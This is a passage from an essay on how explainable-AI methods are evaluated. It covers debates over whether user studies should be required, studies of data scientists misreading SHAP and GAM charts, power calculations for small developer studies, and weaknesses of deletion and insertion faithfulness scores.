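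Such cases are common enough to matter. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 52.9% of respondents named debugging as a goal of their project, compared with 58.8% who named enhancing trust and 8.8% who named compliance with regulations. Respondents could choose several goals, so many of the debugging projects may have had other aims too.

A better model can't meet every social need. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) gives the example of an online lender that must by law tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Making the model more accurate doesn't satisfy that law. Applicants need reasons they can understand and perhaps act on, and the obvious way to check whether they have them is to test the explanations on applicants. The argument from purpose is strong in this case but much weaker for a tool that only engineers use.

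Even a tool built for engineers helps patients through a person. The tool informs a developer, the developer changes the model, and the changed model helps the patient. Suppose engineers spend three weeks with a new heatmap tool and raise a model's accuracy on films from other hospitals from 70% to 82%. Patients benefit, but the tool may have contributed little. Three weeks of studying the errors without heatmaps might have raised the accuracy to 80%, in which case the tool added only two of the twelve points. Measuring the tool's contribution requires observing comparable developers who do the same job without it, though the study doesn't need to include patients.

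Pičulin and colleagues recommend higher methodological standards for user studies, more appreciation of good ones and less reliance on functional evaluation. These recommendations are milder than the paper's title might suggest, because conferences could adopt all of them without requiring a user study for every new method they publish.

### Explanations are for making decisions

Hullman and colleagues think researchers have made a basic mistake in treating explanations as ends in themselves. They argue that an explanation is valuable only insofar as it leads to better outcomes in a well-defined task. Following statistical decision theory, they define a task by the possible states of the world, the probabilities of those states, the actions someone can choose from, and a score for each combination of action and state. The person sees some information, chooses an action without knowing the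 true state, and receives the corresponding score.

Once a task is defined this way, Hullman and colleagues can measure the value of an explanation in three ways. Suppose a developer has to decide whether to release each of many X-ray models or send it back for retraining. She scores one point for each correct decision, and 30% of the models should be retrained because they rely on a scanner tag. If she released every model without looking, she would be right 70% of the time. An ideal reasoner using all the test data perfectly might be right 95% of the time. Hullman and colleagues call this difference of 25 percentage points the theoretic value of explanation. They recommend calculating it first, because researchers can't judge an explanation using a task on which even an ideal reasoner gains almost nothing.

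To calculate the human-complementary value, the researcher has developers make their decisions without explanations, then works out how much an ideal reasoner with the full data could improve on them. If the ideal reasoner would be right 95% of the time, developers who are right 90% of the time could gain only 5 points, while those who are right 72% of the time could gain 23.

Only the behavioral value requires showing explanations to people. The researcher gives explanations to a random half of the developers and compares their scores with those of the other half. Suppose the explanations add three points. That is more than half of the possible improvement for developers who started at 90%, but only about an eighth for those who started at 72%. A user study that reported only the three points would hide this difference. A result of zero is just as hard to interpret. In *Why does explainable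 AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman writes that studies often find that explanations don't help much, and that readers can't tell whether to blame the explanations or a task that left little room for help.

Hullman and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the model's prediction learns nothing new from an ordinary heatmap, because the software calculates the heatmap from those two things. The proof uses a theorem about comparing sources of information that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s.

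If a heatmap helps people, it does so because they reason imperfectly. It may save them effort or draw their attention to something they would have missed. Its benefit depends on the reader's limitations, so nobody can calculate it from the heatmap and the data alone. This is a more exact reason for human evidence than the arguments from meaning and purpose provide. Hullman and colleagues therefore expect anyone who proposes a new method to supply a model of how people will use it, even before any experiment.

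The proof doesn't cover every tool for developers, because it assumes that the reasoner already has everything the software used to calculate the explanation. A developer who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can learn something new from a tool that reads the network's internal activity, and so could an ideal reasoner in her position. For such a tool, a researcher can show by calculation that its output contains useful information, but the calculation doesn't show whether developers manage to extract it.

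Hullman and colleagues demonstrated this gap with two language networks trained on online comments, only one of which had toxic comments in its training data. A judge had to tell from a sparse autoencoder's output whether a network had been trained on the toxic comments. The researchers calculated that the three most important dictionary entries contained nearly all the useful information. But the judge's accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three entries and by 4 points with five, so the judge didn't use most of the available information.

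In this demonstration, Hullman and colleagues prompted a language model, Qwen3-14B, to make the decisions in place of people. The result is therefore evidence about Qwen3-14B and only suggestive about human auditors. Sokol and Vogt doubt that such substitutes can produce meaningful results at all, because they think each setting in which people use explanations is too complex and specific to simulate.

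They also reanalysed published experiments with real participants. In one, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, with the help of an AI and several kinds of explanation, including some written by experts. Explanations changed average accuracy by between minus 2 and plus 1 percentage points. Hullman and colleagues calculated that, with one exception, the explanations contained almost no useful information that the participants' own judgments lacked, which may explain the small effect. They say that their framework would have predicted this result, but they did the calculation after the results were known, so it is not yet clear how well the framework would predict a new study.

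The argument from use supports task-based tests as much as it supports user studies. For debugging, Hullman and colleagues define the action as the repaired model and the score as its accuracy on new data. For auditing, the action is naming the bias in the training data, and the score is one for a correct answer and zero otherwise. They also discuss a tool that shows developers which concepts a network has learned, which a researcher could score by how many distinct concepts developers identify or by how much the network improves afterwards. Hullman and colleagues find the improvement more compelling.

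A researcher can sometimes obtain such a score without any participants. In another of their examples, a practitioner uses importance scores to choose a limited number of inputs for the most accurate model possible. If the practitioner always keeps the ten inputs with the highest scores, a short program can select them, train the model and measure its accuracy. The program can't replace a practitioner who weighs the scores against what he knows about the inputs. The case for participants therefore depends on how much judgment the decision takes. Renaming an explanation has a similar limit, since it helps only when nobody has to interpret the explanation.

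Biecek and Samek come close to this position when they write that a good method provides a measurable benefit. Hullman and colleagues go further and ask that the paper introducing a method name the task and say how the method's users would do it better. An author who appeals to measurable benefit to refuse a study on the general public can hardly object to that, since the author should be able to say what a measurable benefit is and how to measure it.

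The argument from use is hardest to make when nobody can define the task beforehand. Some readers of Hullman's post objected that explanations can matter apart from any score. One gave the example of a radiologist who is answerable for her decisions and may reasonably refuse to rely on an unexplained model, even an accurate one. Another pointed out that an explanation can reveal that the score leaves out something people care about. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover badly specified decision problems, but she suspects that most vague explainability research is vague because researchers struggle to state their goals, not because they are studying such problems.

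Developers looking for Biecek and Samek's "unknown unknowns" have a better excuse than most for not defining a task, because the definition requires a list of the possible states of the world, which they can't write in advance. An engineer who discovers that a network can tell which hospital an X-ray came from has learned something important before there is any decision to score. Other engineers can still score her discovery later by checking whether the network really uses this ability and whether correcting it helps. They can also count how many such discoveries each tool leads to.

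### What most user studies are like

A user study can supply the missing evidence only if it is done well. Pičulin and colleagues examined 607 explainability papers that include user studies, nearly five times the number Suh and colleagues found, which is further reason to think their 0.7% figure is too low. Pičulin and colleagues conclude that most of the studies lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. Most also involve users and applications that bear little resemblance to real ones.

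A baseline is the result participants reach by other means, such as working without the tool. Some comparisons are hardly better than having no baseline. Suh and colleagues describe papers that asked participants whether the new method was more explainable than a clearly worse alternative, such as one containing grammatical errors. Other papers asked only, "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?" Many papers did not disclose the participants' expertise, workplace, or relationship to the authors, so some participants may have had reasons to judge the method favorably.

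User studies need placebo explanations because people respond to being given a reason even when it is empty. Sokol and Vogt recall a 1978 psychology experiment in which people asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. For small requests, saying "because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a genuine reason. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) applies this idea to explainable AI. It predicts that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will make users more satisfied than none, and therefore considers a control group without explanations a poor standard of comparison.

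The effect may extend beyond satisfaction. Hullman and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. Heatmaps highlighting the words most important to the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while heatmaps highlighting random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap (7 to 13 points for the real heatmaps and 3 to 10 for the random ones), so the true difference could be larger or smaller than three points. But without the random heatmaps, the whole gain would have seemed to come from the content of the explanations.

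A test of a debugging tool could go wrong in the same way. Engineers who receive heatmaps may find more faults because the heatmaps make them look at each film for longer. That would be a real benefit, but a team could get it more easily by telling engineers to take their time. Giving some of the engineers heatmaps made for other films would help separate this effect from the effect of the information in the heatmaps, but it would require more engineers, who are already scarce.

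Standards may be low partly because user studies are fairly new to the field. The review *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) covers 220 papers with user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022, 209 of them from 2019 or later. Sokol and Vogt believe that researchers adopted user studies as the gold standard before anyone had done the groundwork. Researchers tend to reuse protocols from earlier papers, some of them questionable, or invent new ones. As a result, their findings are hard to compare and sometimes contradict each other. Explanations helped less than expected in some studies, had no effect in others, and in others made people worse at the task.

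Borrowing a study protocol is especially risky for developer tools. Suppose a team takes a procedure in which members of the public rate heatmaps of animal photographs, and uses it to have engineers rate a map of network connections. Engineers are the right participants, but their ratings won't show whether the map helps them find faults, which is what matters. Sokol and Vogt add that a flawed user study is hard to repair. A researcher who chose the wrong computed score can calculate another from the same outputs, but one who asked forty engineers the wrong question has to recruit participants again.

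The audit by Pičulin and colleagues can support either side of the argument about requiring user studies. They rightly take it as a reason to do better studies. Badly designed experiments don't show that well-designed ones would be uninformative, and if most existing studies are weak, researchers know less about the value of their methods than one would expect from the number of studies. A reviewer could reasonably respond by asking for a baseline, a placebo and participants who resemble the real users.

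All 607 papers include user studies, but most of those studies are weak. A reviewer who asks only for "a user study" is likely to get another weak one, because an author under pressure to publish will choose the easiest study that qualifies, such as asking twenty students a yes-or-no question. The audit can't show how often reviewers' requests have led to weak studies, since some authors must have run them without being asked. It does show that including a user study is a poor guarantee of good evidence. Suh and colleagues' count is also a poor measure of the quality of evidence, because they gave full marks to any paper that included an experiment with people, even the kinds of experiment they criticise.

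Sokol and Vogt propose asking for user studies less often and more carefully. They compare an explainability system to software, whose parts engineers test separately before testing the whole. A new algorithm that produces a well-established type of explanation would need only computational tests, while a new type of explanation, or a new way of presenting one, would need testing with users. They say this would spare researchers "multiple superfluous user studies".

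Sokol and Vogt's main example of an established type of explanation is the counterfactual, which describes what change to an input would have produced a different result. They consider it thoroughly tested with humans. Many of the newest tools for developers, such as sparse autoencoders and maps of network connections, would be much less likely to qualify as established. They are new types of explanation, and lay people's success with counterfactuals is no evidence that engineers can use them. Under their rule, an author who introduces such a tool would still need to run a user study with developers.

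## What studies with developers as users have found, and what they can detect

Biecek and Samek assume that developers can cope with complicated explanations. If developers reliably read technical output correctly, a researcher loses less by skipping the user study. Researchers can test this assumption by giving developers a tool and comparing what the developers conclude from its output with what the output means.

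### Data scientists and two common tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), ran such a test of two widely used tools with data scientists and other machine learning practitioners. One was SHAP, the feature-attribution method that Biecek and Samek consider useful to both developers and end users. The other builds a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up separate contributions from each input, such as a person's age. Software can draw each contribution as a curve, so a GAM needs no separate explanation method. SHAP was used to explain a more complex model that was about as accurate as the GAM.

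Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. They then built these problems into census data from 1994, which the models used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, people often fill gaps in their data with the average value. To reproduce this problem, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the predictions spike at that age. Eleven data scientists each explored the data, a trained model and one of the tools with the help of a printed tutorial, and answered questions that pointed towards each problem.

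The scoring was generous, with credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for asking for more tests. Even so, participants found only about 2.5 of the six problems on average, and two of the six were poor tests of whether someone could read the tool. Ten of the eleven participants doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, which they could have guessed without seeing a chart. Eight recognised that explanations of 20 errors were not enough to show how to improve the model, so success there meant declining to rely on the tool. The other four problems required participants to notice something in the data or charts, and they did so in 11 of 44 cases. Four people noticed the spike at 38, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category.

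Participants nevertheless rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wasn't sure what caused the spike but decided that it "makes sense" because the explanation clearly showed it. Another ran a separate statistical test and concluded "All's good!" when it agreed with SHAP about age, but the two agreed because both relied on the same altered data. A third admitted to not fully grasping SHAP values but trusted the tool because it was popular. Two people instead used their tool too little, one of them after struggling to work out how SHAP calculated its scores.

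Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and tools. About half saw the real charts, and the others saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. Both groups were equally confident that the explanations were reasonable, equally willing to deploy the model and equally unlikely to voice suspicions. However, people who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model itself was reasonable. Overall, about two-thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

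Every chart had an axis showing a score. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe that score for a chart of a single prediction, and only 1.9% could for the other two kinds of chart. About half didn't understand the score at all, and many of them mistook it for the model's prediction or the correct answer.

Machine learning experience helped participants only a little. Those with more of it read the charts more accurately, were more reluctant to deploy the model, and were less confident that the explanations were reasonable. Kaur and colleagues call the correlation between experience and confidence strong, but at −0.17 it accounts for only about 3% of the variation. One participant with four years' experience saw nothing wrong with the rearranged charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in age.

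So technical training doesn't guarantee that people read technical output correctly. The study doesn't show that the tools are useless, because every participant had one, and people without a tool might have found fewer problems. The participants also had little time, about 44 minutes in the survey, and someone who works with SHAP every day may read it better. Biecek and Samek could fairly reply that they have a more specialised reader in mind, but they would need a user study with such readers to support that.

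### What practitioners report

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of whom said explainability methods had helped in a recent project (44.1% significantly and 32.4% moderately). However, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

Of the 34 respondents, 26 found the methods at least moderately helpful and 15 didn't know how to check them, so at least seven must have been in both groups. Those seven may have been right that the methods helped. A developer who follows a heatmap to a fault, and then confirms the fault by other means, has good reason to find the heatmap helpful even if she can't say how faithful it is. But she won't know how many other faults she missed by following it.

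The respondents' choice of methods resembles the behaviour that Kaur and colleagues observed. Ease of implementation or good documentation was a reason for 52.9% of respondents and popularity for 47.1%, while only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research. The most common check, used by 44.1%, was to compare explanations with expert knowledge, which tests whether they are plausible but not whether they are faithful. Only four of the 34 respondents had run a user study.

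Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. These figures exclude the nine of the original 43 respondents who used only models simple enough to interpret directly, so the 76.5% does not reflect people who do without explainability methods. Even if the remaining 34 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 88%. Moshkovitz and colleagues also point out that Kaur and colleagues had already found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

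### More recent studies with developers

Kaur and colleagues tested charts of tabular data. Many newer tools produce quite different output, such as a sparse autoencoder's dictionary entries, and are meant for machine learning engineers and interpretability researchers. User studies with such people were uncommon at least until 2022. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* found that 23 of 220 papers with user studies (10.5%) were aimed only at technical experts, a category that included anyone with a programming background. Another 28 combined technical experts with lay people or with experts in other fields.

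Some studies from 2025 involve developers but address different questions. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) had 194 participants on a graduate course design explanations for a device that screens for diabetic eye disease. Each spent about eight hours on the task. Most could use the software libraries that generate technical explanations, but what they wrote was often technically flawed or unsuitable for nurses and patients. This supports the claim that people who produce explanations are poor judges of what others will understand, but it provides little evidence about how well developers read explanations meant for developers.

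*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) studies a task closer to a developer's real work. A concept bottleneck model bases its predictions on a list of concepts, and a developer can remove any that shouldn't matter, such as the background in a photograph of a bird. In six sessions, computer science graduate students marked the concepts they considered spurious in four tasks. The university's ethics office told the researchers they didn't need to apply for approval, because the research concerned the debugging method and collected no information about its users. Ethics review therefore needn't be a major obstacle to similar studies, though another university might decide differently.

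In interviews for *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), many practitioners said they still debug by manual inspection. Some rely on print statements, logs and small tests. One had written scripts that put the details of every failure into a table, and another preferred to have ChatGPT write code for investigating a problem. A new tool has to improve on these methods, so a control group should be free to use them. A study that withheld them from everyone and gave half of the developers heatmaps would exaggerate the value of the heatmaps.

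Interviews can also guide the design of a tool, as they did for *VibE* (2025), a visual system that helps developers find groups of images on which a model does badly. But learning what developers need doesn't test whether they read a tool's output correctly. Despite this work, Kaur and colleagues' experiment still needs to be repeated with newer tools and the specialists who use them.

### Fraud analysts

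An experiment with experts in another field compared decisions made with and without explanations, which Kaur and colleagues' study did not do. Chen and Talwalkar's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes the experiment, which their group at Carnegie Mellon ran with Feedzai, a financial start-up. Professional fraud analysts judged past online purchases that the researchers already knew to be fraudulent or legitimate. In one condition, the analysts saw only the model's score. In the others, they also saw an explanation from SHAP, LIME or Tree Interpreter, all popular methods. None of the explanations improved the analysts' decisions.

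The group also tested explanations on a simplified version of a different task, matching papers to suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explainability methods thought they helped, but these participants made worse decisions than those who saw no highlights. A method designed for the task, which highlighted similar passages in the two documents without explaining the model, did improve decisions. So participants' decisions had room to improve, and participants could use help that suited the task.

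These results don't transfer directly to developers, who decide whether to change the model rather than whether to block a purchase. An explanation that doesn't improve an analyst's decision might still show a developer that the model relies on an irrelevant field in the payment form. Chen and Talwalkar's summary also omits the number of analysts and the margin of error, so "no improvement" could mean that the explanations didn't help or that the study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

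### Why expert studies stay small

Expert studies are rare and small in computer security. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed research on explainable machine learning in that field and found that only 14% of it included user studies, with a median of 8 participants. They focus mainly on tools for security analysts and don't ask for user studies of tools that only a model's designers use, but their reasons for the shortage also apply to designers.

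The main reason researchers skip user studies with experts is that experts' time is expensive. Nadeem and colleagues mention a simple tool that took analysts a full day to get used to. At that rate, a study with 20 analysts would take 20 working days of their time before any measurement began. Many researchers instead present a few worked examples, which lets them pick ones where the explanation succeeded.

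Recruitment is hard even in a company full of suitable people. Kaur and colleagues advertised their first study on a mailing list at a large technology company and got 24 qualified volunteers. They had to meet participants in person, and more than half of the volunteers worked too far away to take part.

The experts who are easiest to recruit are often the inventors' colleagues, and some may have helped build the tool. They already know how to read its output, and they may know which fault the experimenter has in mind. For a very new tool, there may be no other qualified readers, so the researcher has to train outsiders first. Researchers who recruit outsiders may still have a stake in the result. Rich Caruana, a co-author of Kaur and colleagues' study, had published work on GAMs, and participants understood the GAM charts better than the SHAP charts. However, the team publicly registered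 its planned comparisons before analysing the survey, which made it harder to select a favourable result.

Researchers can save experts' time by eliminating weak explanations before a study begins. Chen and Talwalkar propose training a second model on everything a participant would see, including the explanation, and checking how well it predicts the right answer. If the explanation doesn't improve the model's predictions, it is less likely to help a person. When the group tried this on the fraud task, the results agreed with the analysts' results. But Chen and Talwalkar don't consider this method a replacement for user studies, because the second model isn't designed to imitate how people make decisions.

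### The smallest benefit a study can detect

Suppose a researcher asks developers to judge whether each of ten models relies on a misleading cue. She gives half of the developers a new tool and compares the average accuracy of the two groups. Some developers are better at this task than others, so the averages would probably differ a little even if the tool did nothing.

The typical chance difference between the average scores of two groups of developers, called the standard error, is *s* × √(2/*n*). Here *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average, and *n* is the number of developers in each group.

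Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a benefit where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the only question is whether the tool helps, the observed difference has to be at least 1.645 standard errors. For 80% of studies to reach that threshold, the true benefit has to be a further 0.842 standard errors above it. Together these give:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.49 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

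With a standard deviation of 0.173, or 17.3 percentage points, and 50 developers in each group, about as many as Baer and colleagues had in their time-series experiment, the smallest detectable difference is 2.49 × 0.173 × 0.2, or 8.6 percentage points. With 8 in each group, it is about 22 points. But the median of 8 in computer security is for the whole study, and splitting 8 people into two groups of 4 raises the smallest detectable difference to about 30 points. A tool that raised accuracy from 60% to 75% would be a great success, but a study with two groups of 4 would miss that improvement about two times in three.

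Small studies can also mislead when they find an effect. Suppose a tool really adds 5 points and each group has 8 people. The result will be statistically significant only if the observed difference is above about 14 points, which happens roughly one time in seven. Every significant result will therefore put the tool's benefit at nearly three times its true size or more. If researchers publish only the significant results, readers will greatly overestimate the tool's benefit.

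Real effects may be even smaller. In the experiment on deceptive hotel reviews that Hullman and colleagues reanalysed, real heatmaps outperformed random ones by 3 points. With the standard deviation used here, detecting that difference would take more than 400 people per group. Studies with crowdworkers can reach that size, but it would be very hard to recruit that many interpretability researchers.

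These calculations are simple, but few researchers report doing them. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* found that 88.2% of its 220 papers gave no reason for the number of participants, which makes a finding of no difference harder to interpret. Kaur and colleagues found that nonsensical charts didn't reduce willingness to deploy. That finding would have meant very little with eight participants, but nearly 100 people saw each version, so the study would probably have detected a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

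### Getting more from a few developers

A researcher who can't find more developers can use the ones she has more efficiently. In the example, scores vary partly because developers differ in skill and partly because each of them is lucky or unlucky on particular models. For someone who is right 75% of the time, luck alone gives a standard deviation of 13.7 points over ten judgments. Differences in skill then account for another 10.6 points. (The squares of the two add up to the square of 17.3.)

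Giving each developer 40 judgments instead of ten halves the effect of luck but doesn't change the differences in skill between developers. If each developer works both with and without the tool, the researcher can compare each person's two sets of results, which removes those differences from the comparison.

| Participants and tasks | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 100 developers, half with the tool, 10 judgments each | 8.6 points |
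| 16 developers, half with the tool, 10 judgments each | 22 points |
| 8 developers, half with the tool, 10 judgments each | 30 points |
| 8 developers, half with the tool, 40 judgments each | 22 points |
| 8 developers, all working both ways, 20 judgments each way | 12 points |
| 8 developers, all working both ways, 40 judgments each way | 8.5 points |

With the right design, a study with eight developers can detect about as small a difference as one with a hundred. The table's figures are slightly too low for such small groups, since an exact calculation gives values up to about 15% higher. They also assume that the tool helps every developer equally. If it helps some a great deal and others not at all, adding tasks can't make up for having too few developers. Eight engineers from one laboratory also may not resemble engineers elsewhere.

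When each developer works both with and without the tool, the order matters because people learn and get tired as they go. The researcher can balance out tiredness by having half of the developers start with the tool and half without it, but learning is harder to correct for. A developer who uses the tool to discover that a model relies on scanner tags will look for them later without the tool, which raises her unaided score and makes the tool seem less useful than it was. Using unrelated faults for the work with and without the tool reduces this problem, but the faults must then be equally hard to find.

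When each participant does more tasks, the tasks are usually shorter. Eighty judgments at two minutes each take less than three hours, but 80 faults at an hour each would take two working weeks. A study with many tasks is therefore likely to measure quick decisions about prepared examples, which are a small part of debugging.

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking while they work. Eight people are far too few to measure a modest benefit, but they are often enough to reveal a problem. If 30% of developers misread a chart in a particular way, the chance that at least one of eight does so is about 94%. The recordings can also show why they misread it. Kaur and colleagues learned from 11 people that some data scientists explain away suspicious results, then used a survey to measure how common such misunderstandings were. Think-aloud sessions can't show how common a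 problem is or whether developers would do better without the tool. Talking may also make people work more carefully than usual.

In field use, developers work with the tool for weeks or months as part of their ordinary work. This gives them time to learn it and can reveal problems that never come up in a laboratory, such as trouble fitting explanations into their workflow, which 38.2% reported in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey. Field use also offers the best chance of observing Biecek and Samek's "unknown unknowns", because nobody has to choose the faults beforehand. But if developers find nine faults in a month with the tool, nobody knows how many they would have found without it, or how many they missed. Studies with planted faults avoid that uncertainty but are much less realistic.

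### Why satisfaction ratings need a placebo

Asking developers whether they like a tool is much easier than measuring what they achieve with it, because it requires no long tasks and no correct answers to score against. But developers may rate a tool highly because its charts look professional, because they are pleased to receive any explanation at all, or because a colleague built it. Comparing their ratings with ratings of a placebo explanation helps researchers find out whether the ratings depend on the content.

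The chess experiment in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* shows how ratings and performance can diverge. Crowdworkers solved up to ten practice puzzles, in which software recommended a move after a mistake. One group got only the recommendation. A placebo group also got an empty reason, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third group got the recommendation with a useful reason, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then tried up to five test puzzles without help. Participants scored higher for solving a puzzle quickly and in few moves.

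On the test puzzles, the average score was 0.129 with useful explanations, 0.102 with placebo explanations and 0.110 with none. The difference between useful and placebo explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.024). The placebo group had scored 0.130 during practice, so its score fell by about a fifth once the recommendations stopped. But the three groups didn't differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.50), their satisfaction with the software (p = 0.85) or how well they thought it explained things (p = 0.21). Ratings alone would not have shown that one group had learned more than another.

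The experiment didn't bear out the authors' prediction that even placebo explanations would satisfy people more than none. They suggest that the explanations may have annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. Useful explanations didn't score significantly better than none either. The authors go too far in concluding that people are equally satisfied with any coherent explanation. Only 32 people in the placebo group and 35 in the useful group answered the questionnaire, so the study could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. The authors also excluded 44% of the attempts at test puzzles as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes, and the scores depend on that choice.

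Crowdworkers learning chess also differ greatly from engineers debugging a network. The rearranged charts in Kaur and colleagues' survey are better evidence about technical users. Those charts were worse than a placebo because they were misleading, yet people with machine learning experience rated them about as reasonable as the real ones. A high rating from developers is therefore weak evidence that a tool's output is informative unless the same developers, or similar ones, rate a placebo lower. Most of the studies that Pičulin and colleagues audited had no placebo.

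Comparing a tool with engineers' usual methods can show whether it helps them find more faults, whatever the reason, without a placebo. A placebo is needed only to support a claim that the improvement comes from what the explanations reveal about the model. If eight developers each work with and without the tool, adding a placebo condition increases the number of tasks they have to do by half.

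## Tests that need no people: does the explanation match the model?

A researcher who can't recruit enough developers can still test an explainability method computationally. Good computational tests would also strengthen Biecek and Samek's case against requiring user studies. Most of these tests concern faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches what the network relies on. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a list of those things to check against, so researchers test it indirectly by altering the input, altering the model, or building a problem whose answer they know in advance.

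### Deleting the most important parts first

If a heatmap correctly identifies the pixels that matter most, removing them should change the model's output more than removing other pixels. The two most popular scores based on this idea come from *RISE* (2018), which also introduced a heatmap method of the same name. To calculate the deletion score, software removes pixels from most to least important and records the model's probability for the class after each removal. An early drop in probability leaves a small area under the curve, so a smaller area is better. For the insertion score, the software starts without the pixels and adds them in the same order, so a larger area is better. *RISE* recommends both scores partly because they reduce the need for large-scale human evaluation.

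A model small enough to check by hand shows what the deletion score measures. It computes 3a + 2b + 0c + 1d, and all four inputs are 1, so the output is 6. One explanation ranks the inputs a, b, d, c. Setting them to zero in that order gives outputs of 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0. The score is the area under the curve of these outputs. Each step adds the average of two neighbouring outputs, so the total is 4.5 + 2 + 0.5 + 0, or 7. Another explanation ranks the inputs c, d, b, a, which gives outputs of 6, 6, 5, 3 and 0 and an area of 17. Lower is better, so the first explanation correctly scores better than the second, which puts the useless input c at the top.

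Researchers also delete an input by setting it to its average across the data instead of to zero. Suppose input a averages 1 and the other inputs average 0. Deleting a then doesn't change the model's output, because a already has its average value, so a different ranking scores best.

| Order of deletion | Outputs with zero | Area | Outputs with averages | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, d, c | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 7 | 6, 6, 4, 3, 3 | 17.5 |
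| b, d, a, c | 6, 4, 3, 0, 0 | 10 | 6, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 14.5 |
| c, d, b, a | 6, 6, 5, 3, 0 | 17 | 6, 6, 5, 3, 3 | 18.5 |

Both results are correct. A developer who suspects that the model shouldn't use input a at all should replace it with zero, to see how much of the output depends on it. To find out why this case scored 6 when a typical case scores 3, she should replace inputs with their averages. Here a has a typical value, so it explains none of the difference. A deletion score therefore measures faithfulness only relative to a question, which the researcher sets by choosing the replacement value.

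Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models like this one, the choice of replacement affects which methods score best. When deleted inputs are replaced with zero, the best possible score goes to methods that use both an input's weight and its value, including RISE, but when deletion means adding random noise, it goes to methods that use the weight alone. If b is 2 instead of 1, for example, 3a contributes 3 to the output and 2b contributes 4. Setting b to zero then changes the output more than setting a to zero, but the same amount of noise has a larger effect when added to a.

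The problem is at least as large in real networks. Picard and colleagues calculated deletion scores for more than 15 feature-attribution methods on a standard image network, using over 2,000 photographs. They replaced pixels with noise, a single value such as zero or the average, shuffled pixels from the same area, and several other substitutes. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement that they consider the deletion score unreliable for comparing methods. They also point out that someone could choose the replacement to favour a particular method.

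Insertion scores gave a much more stable ranking, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring. The insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement pixels, which is unlike the network's training images. They found that 80% of the insertion score came from images that were still far from normal. A method can therefore score well by quickly making the image look normal, even if it hasn't found the pixels that matter for the original photograph. The replacement pixels also aren't neutral, because for most types of replacement the network confidently predicted a class even when the image contained nothing else.

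Deletion has a similar weakness, because a photograph full of grey holes may confuse a network regardless of what the holes used to contain. Picard and colleagues looked for a replacement that removes information without making the image strange, but none of the existing ones they tested did both well. They propose generating a replacement image for each network that leaves the network's second-to-last layer inactive. They report that this is a better compromise, though not a complete solution.

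### Comparing with random choices

Tests on language models have the same problem with replacements. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tests explanations by keeping the 20% of words with the highest scores and removing or replacing the rest. In its illustrative example, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. If only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, the probability is 0.72, so the two words preserve 0.22 of the original 0.28 difference, or 79%. If unrelated words fill the gaps, the probability is 0.61 and the two words preserve only 39%.

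Basu and Chakraborty then compared each explanation with 50 random selections of the same number of words. The most extreme difference between deleting and replacing the remaining words occurred when a small Llama model judged whether one sentence followed from another. Its explanations beat 86.4% of the random selections when the researchers deleted the remaining words, but only 42.6%, which is worse than chance, when they replaced them. The median gap between the two methods on short texts was only 1.7 percentage points, and the choice of method changed the verdict in 5 of 28 comparisons.

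With deletion, explanations did worse than random selections in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method, a problem that a raw score would hide. In half of those 18, the explanations beat between 45% and 50% of the random selections, which is close to a tie. The clearest failures came mostly from methods that gave the highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence.

Basu and Chakraborty separately compared their test with ERASER, an established benchmark that has no random control, on the written reasoning of larger models. The results differed in 53 of 120 comparisons. In 49 of these, the ERASER score was favourable even though the explanation had not done convincingly better than random. Removing almost any text damages the output, so a large drop is weak evidence that an explanation found the right text.

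DeGrave and colleagues avoided much of this trouble when they checked their heatmaps of chest X-rays. They swapped the laterality markers instead of blacking them out, so each film still had an ordinary marker. They also swapped random patches as a control. This took more thought than running a standard deletion test, because they had to decide what a realistic alternative to the marker would be. It also tested only one suspected cue and gave no overall score for the heatmap method.

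### Removing features and retraining

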